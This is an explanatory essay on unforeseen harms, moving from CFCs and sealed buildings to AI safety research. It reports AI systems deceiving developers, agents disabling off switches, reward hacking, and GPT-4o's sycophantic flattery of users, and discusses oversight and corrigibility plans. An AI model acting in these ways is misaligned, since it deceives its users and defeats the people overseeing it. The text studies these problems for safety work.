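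Nobody identified the danger for 46 years. Molina and Rowland then did so by calculation, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. NASA's satellite had recorded very low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. In 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the use of CFCs. The EPA estimates that the treaty, as later strengthened, will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

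Most of the replacements belong to two later families, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) and hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs). The table gives approximate values for one common refrigerant from each family. Warming is over a century, relative to the same mass of carbon dioxide. The last column shows how much of the gas turns into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA).

| Refrigerant | Time in the air | Harms ozone | Warming | Turns into TFA |
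|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 100 years | Yes | Over 10,000 | None |
| HFC-134a | 14 years | No | 1,500 | 7% to 20% |
| HFO-1234yf | Under two weeks | No | Below 1 | Nearly all |

HFCs contain no chlorine, so they do not damage the ozone layer. Scientists had known since the 1970s that such gases trap heat, but the negotiators in Montreal were trying to save ozone and gave warming little weight. Even so, the table shows that HFC-134a was better than CFC-12 for both ozone and the climate. HFCs became a problem because air conditioning spread rapidly, which multiplied the amount in use. In 2016, governments extended the treaty to HFCs in the Kigali Amendment, which could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

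HFOs solve the warming problem by breaking down quickly, but some of them break down into TFA, which is extremely persistent and collects in rivers, lakes and groundwater. Pesticides and other chemicals also produce it. Scientific advisers to the Montreal Protocol have judged the risk from refrigerants to be small at present concentrations. In 2025, German authorities proposed that the European Union classify TFA as toxic to reproduction. Its concentration is rising and it would be very hard to remove, but how much weight to give these concerns remains an open question.

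The ozone layer is recovering. In its September 2025 bulletin, the World Meteorological Organization reported that the 2024 Antarctic ozone hole was shallower than the 1990–2020 average. It expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### Airtight buildings

The 1973 oil embargo made it more expensive to heat outdoor air for ventilation. US ventilation standards had called for about 15 cubic feet of outdoor air per minute (7.1 litres per second) for each person. Energy-saving measures cut this to 5 cubic feet (2.4 litres per second). When the air outside is 20°C colder than the air inside, heating the larger flow takes about 170 watts per person and heating the smaller one about 57. An office of 500 people would therefore save more than 50 kilowatts, and the saving would appear on the next heating bill.

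Reducing ventilation made indoor air more polluted. If a pollutant enters a room at a steady rate, its concentration settles at the outdoor level plus that rate divided by the flow of outdoor air. Cutting the flow to a third therefore triples the rise above the outdoor level. A seated office worker breathes out about 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide a second, which raises the indoor level by about 700 parts per million at the old flow and 2,100 at the new one.

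Formaldehyde behaves in roughly the same way, although materials give off a little less of it as its concentration in the air rises. It came from pressed wood, glues and a foam that contractors pumped into walls as insulation. The Canadian government paid householders to insulate with this foam, then banned it in December 1980 after people complained of illness. US regulators banned the foam from homes and schools in 1982, but a federal court overturned the ban the next year for lack of evidence. People had long known that formaldehyde irritates the eyes and throat. Evidence that it causes cancer in humans took longer to gather, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as a human carcinogen only in 2004.

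Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the soil. By the 1960s, scientists knew that it caused lung cancer in miners, but hardly anyone in the United States tested homes for it. In December 1984, an engineer, Stanley Watras, set off the radiation alarms at a new nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on his way into work. Investigators traced the radiation to his house, where the radon level was nearly 700 times that at which the EPA now advises action. The EPA attributes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States to radon. Only a small part of that total can be due to sealing houses to save energy, because houses differ much more in how much radon enters them than in how airtight they are.

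Office workers had meanwhile begun to report headaches, sore eyes and fatigue that went away when they left the building. In 1984, the World Health Organization suggested that up to 30% of new and refurbished buildings might be drawing unusually many complaints. In 1989, 16 years after cutting the minimum ventilation rate, the American engineering society that writes the standard raised it back to 15 cubic feet per minute per person, and to 20 in offices.

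Airtight buildings involved all the kinds of omission. Engineers knew that people need fresh air, and the ventilation standard still required some. They gave too little weight to pollutants from walls and furniture, and few measurements of radon in homes existed. The long-term effect of breathing a little formaldehyde every day was largely unknown.

### Controllers that learn to ventilate

Computers now make some of these decisions. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by letting it try actions and rewarding the ones that score well. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of the field, describes a typical reward as energy cost plus a penalty for uncomfortable temperatures. A reward like that omits air quality, and in hot or cold weather the controller can save energy by letting in less outdoor air.

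*Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) describes an agent with a reward of this kind. The agent sets ventilation intensity and the heating and cooling temperatures, but its reward covers only energy use and thermal discomfort, and it receives no information about air quality. It might ventilate more in mild weather, because outdoor air can cool a building without air conditioning. The designers also restrict ventilation intensity to between 0.3 and 0.5. The lower limit keeps some air coming in whatever the agent chooses, as the leaky brickwork does in the three-attribute house.

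*Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) simulates a four-zone building over five summer days and includes air quality in the reward. One controller, trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm TD3, loses reward as carbon dioxide rises past about 1,000 parts per million and loses more above 1,100. It used less electricity than a conventional rule-based controller and did better on every reported measure of temperature and carbon dioxide. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 also saved electricity in the same building, but it brought in less outdoor air than the TD3 controller and kept carbon dioxide within the limit less often.

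That result suggests adding the pollutant to the reward can protect air quality without giving up the energy saving. But the two controllers also work by different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The paper notes that their different carbon dioxide settings may explain part of the gap.

Another design leaves the pollutant out of the reward and sets a hard limit on it. In *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (2026), the agent controls an air-handling unit. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, the reward penalises only departures from 22°C, and separate logic overrides any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. This guarantees that the ventilation requirement is met whatever the agent has learned, and nobody has to choose a weight for carbon dioxide in the reward.

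One version of the controller kept carbon dioxide below 910 at peak hours. Another, with extra logic for using outdoor air efficiently, held it almost exactly at 1,000. The paper counts this as a success because the building avoided over-ventilating, and it was one if 1,000 is the right limit. But because the building ran at the limit, the occupants would have been exposed to the full effect of any mistake in setting it.

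Carbon dioxide is also only a proxy for air quality. It comes mostly from people, while formaldehyde comes from furniture and radon from the ground. In a nearly empty office, a controller that follows carbon dioxide will cut the outdoor air while the furniture keeps emitting formaldehyde. Partly for this reason, the American ventilation standard has since 2004 required some outdoor air for each unit of floor area as well as for each person.

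### Whether trial and error can find a slow harm

Engineers mostly work by building something, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), argues that AI will probably turn out well if this method works on it, so safety researchers should concentrate on cases where it doesn't. He discusses several ways the method can fail. A system's abilities may jump suddenly, or it may behave well to deceive its makers. Training on human approval, which a later section covers, may hide problems. People may fail to ask the right question, as with the fusion generator. Or the harm may develop too slowly to appear in a test.

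His example of a slow harm is leaded petrol. He writes that the problems were not obvious and took a long time to appear, and that only a large-scale test lasting decades would have revealed them.

Experts predicted the most important danger of leaded petrol before the first gallon was sold, although the loss of IQ at low doses was largely unforeseen. A survey of lead in street dust and in people's blood, repeated every few years, would have shown exposure rising long before anyone could prove that it was lowering children's intelligence. The 1925 committee asked for research of roughly this sort, but the follow-up, which the government left to the company selling the additive, failed.

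The history does support Wentworth in another way. The official who turned down a year of experiments in 1922, on the grounds that ordinary use would reveal any risk, relied on the method Wentworth distrusts. So did Hayhurst when he cited 27 months without reported poisonings. Both treated a lack of reported harm as evidence of safety, over a period too short for the effects of a slow poison to appear.

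Wentworth also argues that people who lack expertise can't easily tell good experts from bad ones. He imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. If one adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another claims that the stranger is performing a ritual that lets people see distant places, the lord has no easy way to find out who is right. US senators faced a milder version of this problem in 1966, when Kehoe and Patterson gave them opposite accounts of lead. Kehoe had decades of data and Patterson was an outsider to medicine, but the senators could at least have asked who paid for the data.

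CFCs fit the argument better than the example Wentworth chose. Midgley could have tested any number of refrigerators without seeing damage to the stratosphere. People still found the harm by working out what must happen to a gas that nothing destroys. Someone who understands a mechanism well enough can predict a slow harm without trial and error. That is encouraging, but the discovery depended on two chemists happening to ask a question that nobody had asked in 46 years.

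In buildings, the method worked quite well for harms that people could feel. Ventilation rates were raised again because people got headaches and sore eyes, and the extra air also diluted pollutants that nobody could feel. A harm that develops slowly is easier to correct when it comes with early symptoms. Radon causes none, and its discovery in Pennsylvania depended on a man with a contaminated house working somewhere with radiation alarms.

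Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, replied to Wentworth in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He considers whether developers could start with a roughly corrigible AI, one that mostly accepts correction and shutdown, and improve it step by step until it is fully corrigible. He imagines a system called Yunna that can run as thousands of copies, each about as capable as a very clever person. Humans control how many copies run, specialists study its internal workings, and it gets rewards for reporting signs of its own scheming. Harms thinks the plan would be reckless and would probably fail. He disagrees with Wentworth only about whether anyone can know in advance that it will fail.

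He groups Wentworth's reasons into three dangers and guesses how likely each is to ruin the plan: 25% for a jump in capabilities, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility is and how to measure it. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He calls this thinking out loud. The chance could be as high as 30% if the dangers tended to occur together, or as low as zero if they tended to occur separately.

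The failures occurred together in the lead industry, where the same companies sold the additive, paid for the research and controlled what the Bureau of Mines could publish. When failures cluster like this, a project is more likely to avoid all of them, but a project with one failure is also likely to have the others, leaving nobody in a position to report the problem.

Harms asks whether plenty of fields make progress despite problems as awkward as these. A commenter answers that mostly they don't, arguing that people who measure one thing as evidence about another usually misunderstand how the two are connected. In the commenter's view, the fields that do advance have some way round the difficulty, such as customers who can recognise a bad product. The same commenter objects that rewarding Yunna for reports of scheming would train it to produce convincing reports rather than to look for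 scheming.

The three histories support the claim in Harms that progress is possible, since leaded petrol is gone from cars, the ozone layer is recovering and offices have more fresh air. They also support the commenter's point that measurements can easily mislead, since Kehoe measured lead in people for decades and drew the wrong conclusion. But customers did little to correct the products. Drivers could feel the extra power but not the lead, so the additive sold well. Patterson was trying to date the Earth when he noticed how much lead was around, and neither he nor Molina and Rowland worked for the companies whose products they criticised. The plan in Harms includes plenty of monitors, and these cases suggest that some should answer to someone other than the developer and be free to measure things nobody has asked about.

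All three corrections also took time, and people had to be able to survive the harm in the meantime. Wentworth argues that hidden problems haven't already killed everyone because wiping out the species was hard to do with twentieth-century technology. Even a successful correction can leave damage behind. Chen and colleagues report that lead from leaded petrol still makes up 30% to 40% of the lead in London's airborne particles, more than twenty years after Britain stopped selling the fuel for ordinary cars.

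## Robots that meet hazards their designers did not foresee

The lead, refrigerant and building industries learned about the harm after they had made their choices. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups of AI researchers looked for ways to make a machine avoid causing harms its designer had never mentioned. They tested their ideas on simulated robots, mostly in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares.

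### A reward written for grass and dirt

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to cross dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward function that scores dirt above grass and tests it on maps that contain only those. Later the robot comes to a field of lava. Alice never thought about lava, so she did not choose the value her reward function gives it, and the robot may drive straight in.

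They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, and take into account which maps she had in mind when she wrote it. A reward that forbade lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps as the one she wrote, so the robot cannot infer from her choice whether she would accept lava.

In the formal version, φ counts the squares of each terrain along a route, and the weights *w* give the true value of a square of each kind, so a route is worth *w* · φ. Alice writes a proxy with weights *w̃*. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a given proxy the better the resulting behaviour on her own maps, *M*, by the true weights:

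P(*w̃* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β *w* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average terrain count of the routes the robot takes on those maps when it follows *w̃*, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true weights:

P(*w* | *w̃*, *M*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w* · φ̃) / *Z*(*w*)

*Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written.

Suppose Alice's map has two routes to the target, one over four squares of dirt and one over two squares of grass. Each square of dirt carries a penalty of 1. The robot initially assigns equal probability to a penalty of 1 or 3 per square of grass. For lava, it assigns a 90% probability to a penalty of 1 and a 10% probability to a penalty of 20. Alice can write a reward that sends the robot over the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and she chooses dirt. With β at 1, she would do this 88% of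 the time if the penalty for grass were 3 and 12% of the time if it were 1, so the robot now assigns an 88% probability to a penalty of 3. Neither route crosses lava, so its probabilities for lava don't change.

On a new map, the robot can cross two squares of dirt and one of lava, or take a detour over six squares of dirt. The lava has an expected penalty of 2.9, so the short route has an expected penalty of 4.9 and the detour 6. A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging ignores the uncertainty the method was used to obtain. Their robot samples several possible sets of weights and picks the route with the smallest worst-case penalty. The short route's penalty could be 22, so the robot takes the detour.

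Inverse Reward Design tested a cautious robot in a gridworld with no lava on the training map and 5% lava on the test maps. In the easier version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava. In the harder one, it received 50 raw numbers for each square, and the designer had not built anything to recognise lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. All the robots did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target squares, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target.

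Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot cautious enough to avoid unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect that the robot will eventually need to ask the designer about such cases. A robot that plans for the worst case must also compare each route with some baseline. If that baseline is its starting position, the robot will tend to stay there when it is very unsure.

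How the method would handle the toxic house depends on whether the sealant is new. If the builder tested his score only on houses with ordinary fillers, and the machine can detect that the sealant is chemically different, it will avoid the sealant even without information about its effect on lungs, but it will also avoid every harmless new sealant.

If the builder's test houses already contained the sealant, the method makes things worse, because it treats the builder's ignorance of the hazard as evidence that the sealant is safe. Suppose the sealant saves 1 unit and, if toxic, does 3 units of harm to health, and the machine starts with a 10% probability that it is toxic. The builder wrote a score that selects the sealant when he could have written one that rejects it. With β at 1, the model gives that choice a probability of 73% if the sealant is harmless and 12% if it is toxic. The probability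 of toxicity therefore falls from 10% to 1.8%.

The mistake comes from assuming that the designer's reward works well where he tested it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up that restates the method, says that the designer knows the true reward implicitly. The builder knows that he values healthy lungs but doesn't know what his houses do to them.

### A price on irreversible change

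Another line of work penalised robots for changing the world, without trying to infer what the designer wanted. This is a looser form of the order to hold every unmentioned attribute fixed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a robot that has a vase in its path with a robot that has to make an omelette. Walking round the vase takes the first robot only a few seconds, but the second has to break eggs to do its task. A flat ban on irreversible changes would prevent the omelette, whereas a penalty can be set high enough that the first robot avoids the vase and low enough that the second still breaks the eggs.

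To penalise a robot for changing the world, a designer needs a baseline to compare the world with and a way to measure how far the world has moved from it. One obvious measure is whether the robot can still return the world to the baseline. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, so the penalty is the same whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred.

Relative reachability fixes this by counting everything the robot has put out of reach. Let *R*(*x*; *z*) be how easily the robot can get from state *x* to state *z*, from 0 for impossible to 1. If *s* is the current state and *b* is the baseline, the penalty is the average, over all states *z*, of

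max(*R*(*b*; *z*) − *R*(*s*; *z*), 0)

A room with two vases and two places where the robot can stand has eight possible states, and the robot can reach all of them while both vases are whole. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, and the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only two, and the penalty is 0.75. So even after breaking one vase, the robot still has a reason to spare the other.

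Krakovna and colleagues built two small tests to show how the wrong baseline leads to odd behaviour. In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the eaten sushi counts as damage, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. In the second, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the vase should have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change. The agent rescues it, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

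A baseline called stepwise inaction avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. To catch delayed effects, such as those of putting a vase on a conveyor belt, the agent also predicts what would happen if it did nothing after the action.

A third test, the box task, comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments in which the agent sees a reward but not its true score, which a separate function calculates to measure how safely it performs. In this task, a box blocks the way to a goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the task and reports the scores for two routes. The direct route pushes the box into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it, and earns a reward of 45 and a true score of 35. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways and earns 43 on both. An agent that sees only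 the reward therefore takes the direct route, which earns 2 more points of reward but 8 fewer points of true score.

The table shows agents' scores with no penalty and with a relative reachability penalty measured from each baseline. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour, and 0 means the behaviour the test was designed to detect. This version of the penalty also applies when an agent makes states slower to reach.

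| Test | No penalty | World at the start | World had the agent never acted | Doing nothing at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase on belt | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

In the sushi and vase tests, a badly chosen baseline did much worse than no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues don't claim to have found every bad incentive of this kind. Their exact measure requires the reachability between all pairs of states, which is impractical to compute in anything much larger than a gridworld.

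### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, considered goals instead of states. Breaking a vase hinders every goal that involves the vase. They reasoned that if an agent stays about as able to pursue a range of arbitrary goals, it probably stays able to pursue the true one, even though nobody has written it down.

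Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most it could earn on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

Suppose there are three extra goals, on which the agent could score 10, 6 and 4 if it did nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner changes these scores to 7, 6 and 3, a total change of 4 out of 20. With λ at 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, the penalty is 0.67 × 4/20, or about 0.13. Pushing the crate sideways changes the scores to 10, 5 and 4, so the penalty is about 0.03.

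The formula penalises gains as well as losses because Turner and colleagues were thinking of an agent that expects people to switch it off. Disabling the switch greatly increases the reward the agent can get on nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

Turner and colleagues tried the method on five gridworlds. An agent with no penalty failed three of them by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling its off switch. An agent that used the full method and had a perfect model of its world passed all five. A version that learned by trial and error, without the model, still disabled the switch. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase-belt tests when it used the "had the agent never acted" baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five with their baseline and a penalty for both gains and losses,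 so the result is stronger evidence for those two choices than for measuring goals instead of states.

In the crate test, five random goals were enough to discourage side effects. If most goals had nothing in common, we would expect to need a huge number. But when λ was above 1, the agent never reached its target, because reaching it ended the episode and made every extra goal unattainable. Finishing the job therefore earned 1 − λ, which is negative.

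### SafeLife

The gridworlds had a few dozen states and one way to go wrong. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered much larger, randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent earns reward for building or removing some patterns and is scored separately on how much it disturbs others. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that the standard measure keeps the level running for a while after the agent has finished, because a small disturbance can keep spreading. The first agents trained on SafeLife did a great deal of damage while earning plenty of reward.

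In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks with only one extra goal. They trained a network to compress what the agent sees into a single number, and the extra goal was to make that number large. This goal was unrelated to the fragile green patterns that they scored for damage. The table compares their agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

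| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

It's surprising that one arbitrary goal did this well, and Turner and colleagues could only guess why. They suspect that wrecking a pattern leaves an agent less able to achieve most goals. Adding more goals made the results worse, which doesn't fit that explanation well and may mean that the agent had learned the extra goals poorly.

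A cruder method, which penalised every cell that differed from its starting value, caused less damage than their method on two of the tasks where nothing else was changing, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent using the cruder method wandered about and usually earned no reward. Their own method failed in a similar way when the penalty was too strong. The main tests used penalties of up to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and above that it stopped moving.

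### The sealant and the penalties

These penalties can apply to a change that no one has judged harmful, which a list of pollutants can't do. In 1928, a planner with a model of the atmosphere could have worked out that releasing CFCs, which almost nothing breaks down, would make it impossible to restore the original atmosphere for about a century. Relative reachability would have penalised the release without any knowledge of ozone.

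The toxic sealant is a harder case because a builder can strip it out of the window frames, but the damage to the occupants' lungs is permanent. A penalty covers that damage only if the machine's model includes lungs and predicts what the gas does to them. The extra goal in SafeLife depended on what the agent could observe, so a gas it couldn't observe wouldn't have affected the penalty. The planning agents in the 2019 gridworlds looked only nine steps ahead, while the sealant takes years to cause harm.

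The choice of baseline can also leave the gas unpenalised. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee on the seats. Similarly, if the builder's standard house already contains the sealant, a machine that leaves it in is not penalised for the gas.

A designer could make the machine heavily penalise any unfamiliar compound. But the penalty depends on how much changes, not on whether the change is bad, so the machine could penalise a safer new sealant as much as a toxic one. Lowering the penalty enough to allow the safer sealant would also allow the toxic one.

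### What an unbroken vase implies

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, looked for a way to tell the changes people mind from the changes they don't, using the state of the world when the robot arrives as evidence. For example, an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room has survived because the people there walk round it.

Their algorithm considers every history that could have led to the present state *s*₀ and asks which preferences θ make that state most likely:

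P(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ), summed over all histories that end in *s*₀

Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times without breaking the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, each crossing has a 50% chance of breaking it, and if she does care, the chance is 5%. The vase would survive five crossings 3% of the time in the first case and 77% of the time in the second. A robot that initially considered the two cases equally likely should now be 96% sure that she cares.

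In the experiments, the robot that reasoned about the past avoided a vase and a toy train that its instructions hadn't mentioned. It also used information that the side-effect penalties couldn't use. After seeing two apples in a basket, it picked more, although its written reward was zero. In another test, the train needed a fresh battery and the instructions didn't mention the train. A robot using relative reachability, one of the penalties, let the train stop because the penalty counted using the battery as a side effect. The robot that reasoned about the past saw that Alice had already used one battery and gave the train another.

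The method failed when the vase stood well away from any route Alice would have taken. She had never had a chance to break it, so its survival was no evidence that she wanted it intact, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered some routes that passed the vase. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later replaced the exact sum over histories with learned models that simulate backwards. The resulting agent could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot of someone performing it.

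This method is poorly suited to the toxic gas, because the state of the world reflects only the dangers people have acted on. A street of houses full of the sealant looks the same as it would if everyone knew about the gas and didn't mind it. The robot could even conclude that people want the gas. The robot in the train experiment inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because that explained the missing battery about as well as her wanting the train to run.

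Shah and colleagues describe a related gap in what the robot can infer. It wouldn't conclude that people want oxygen in the air, because people didn't put it there. The researchers thought this mattered little for household robots but might matter more for more capable systems.

People sometimes act on a danger they can't explain. If earlier occupants had felt ill and started leaving the windows open, the robot could learn something from the open windows even if nobody had identified the gas. A slow, odourless poison may not lead people to form such a habit.

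### Side-effect penalties for language models

All these experiments used small agents trained from scratch for one task. Language-model agents can do far more, and their designers can't list the possible states of an email account or a company's files. Researchers have still adapted both the penalties and the cautious planning to language-model agents.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replaced the extra goals in attainable utility preservation with scores from other models. They tested the idea on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games whose choices people have labelled for harm, deception, theft and other ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions for usefulness. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty for an action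 was the total difference between its five scores and those of a baseline action, the one with the fewest detected violations.

Overman and Bayati also found a way to set λ, which earlier researchers had tuned by hand. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of violations, and after each step λ changes by a small amount:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

With η at 0.1 and a target of 10%, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in ten is a violation. The following results are from ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

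| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

At the loosest target, the agent committed many fewer violations without losing any reward. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations will settle at or below the target in any sequence of situations if the baseline action is always harmless, every other action gets some penalty, and someone or something reports each violation. A bounded delay in the reports matters little. But a harm that nobody ever reports counts as a loss of zero, so the controller would keep relaxing the penalty while the agent recommended the toxic sealant. Overman and Bayati add that a method that controls an average rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

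*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gives an agent text descriptions of the old gridworlds, and the agent has to learn from experience what is dangerous. The descriptions never mention safety or the hidden penalty. The paper also includes office versions of the same problems, such as migrating a database. The agent learns from a one-bit signal, which is much less information than a written list of hazards, but whatever sends the signal has to be able to recognise the danger.

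Raising the penalties on a list of known harms seems to achieve less. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) multiplied the points a model lost for listed outcomes, such as account suspension, by up to 20. This narrowed or slowed the model's search for loopholes but didn't change what it was optimising.

### Several judges who don't know about the gas

Developers have also applied cautious planning under an uncertain reward to language models. They can train several reward models on people's judgements of answers and treat disagreement between the models as a warning. If three reward models score one answer 8, 8 and 2, and another 6, 6 and 5, the wider spread in the first answer's scores is the stronger warning.

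*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three rules for combining such scores. Taking the mean favours the first answer, by 6 to 5.7, while taking the lowest score favours the second, by 5 to 2. The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, and here a multiple of one tenth is enough to favour the second answer. The lowest-score rule closely resembles the robot's choice at the edge of the lava. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds the lowest-score rule into a training method that learns directly from people's preferences. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) selects among a model's answers by a lower confidence bound on the reward.

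The evidence is mixed on whether this kind of caution works best. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on mathematics problems with a panel of unreliable judges. A method that distributed the model's behaviour across the rewards that might be true handled the noise better than taking the judges' lowest score or subtracting the spread of their scores. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that cautious training on a fixed set of data can increase reward hacking when a reasoning model later continues learning from new attempts. It found that when the hacking comes from inputs unlike those the reward model has seen, a model that stays closer to its starting behaviour is not necessarily safer in that later stage, contrary to what developers usually assume.

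For the toxic house, the problem is the feedback used to train the reward models. If a sealant was new to all of them, their scores might differ, which would at least prompt some caution. But if they were all trained on feedback from people who had used the sealant for years and liked it, they would all score it highly. The lowest score would then be nearly as high as the mean, and no rule for combining the scores would keep the sealant out of the house.

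## Chatbots and feeds tuned on what users approve

Companies that run chatbots and social media feeds also learn from satisfied users, much as a reward model might learn from people who like a toxic sealant. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, agreeing with users and praising them too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

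### The GPT-4o update

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, describes the training in more detail. OpenAI trains the model by reinforcement learning, with reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

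The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8, even though the main signal still favours the candid one.

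Before the launch, the update did well on offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions alone, and it launched it.

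The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These reflect the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to increase.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

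The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage, internal signals and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and its first account promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. All of this comes from the company, and outsiders can't easily check its explanation of the cause.

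OpenAI had already named sycophancy and written guidance against it, but was not measuring it at launch. The testers' unease was weak evidence of the problem, and the company gave it too little weight.

### How often models side with the user

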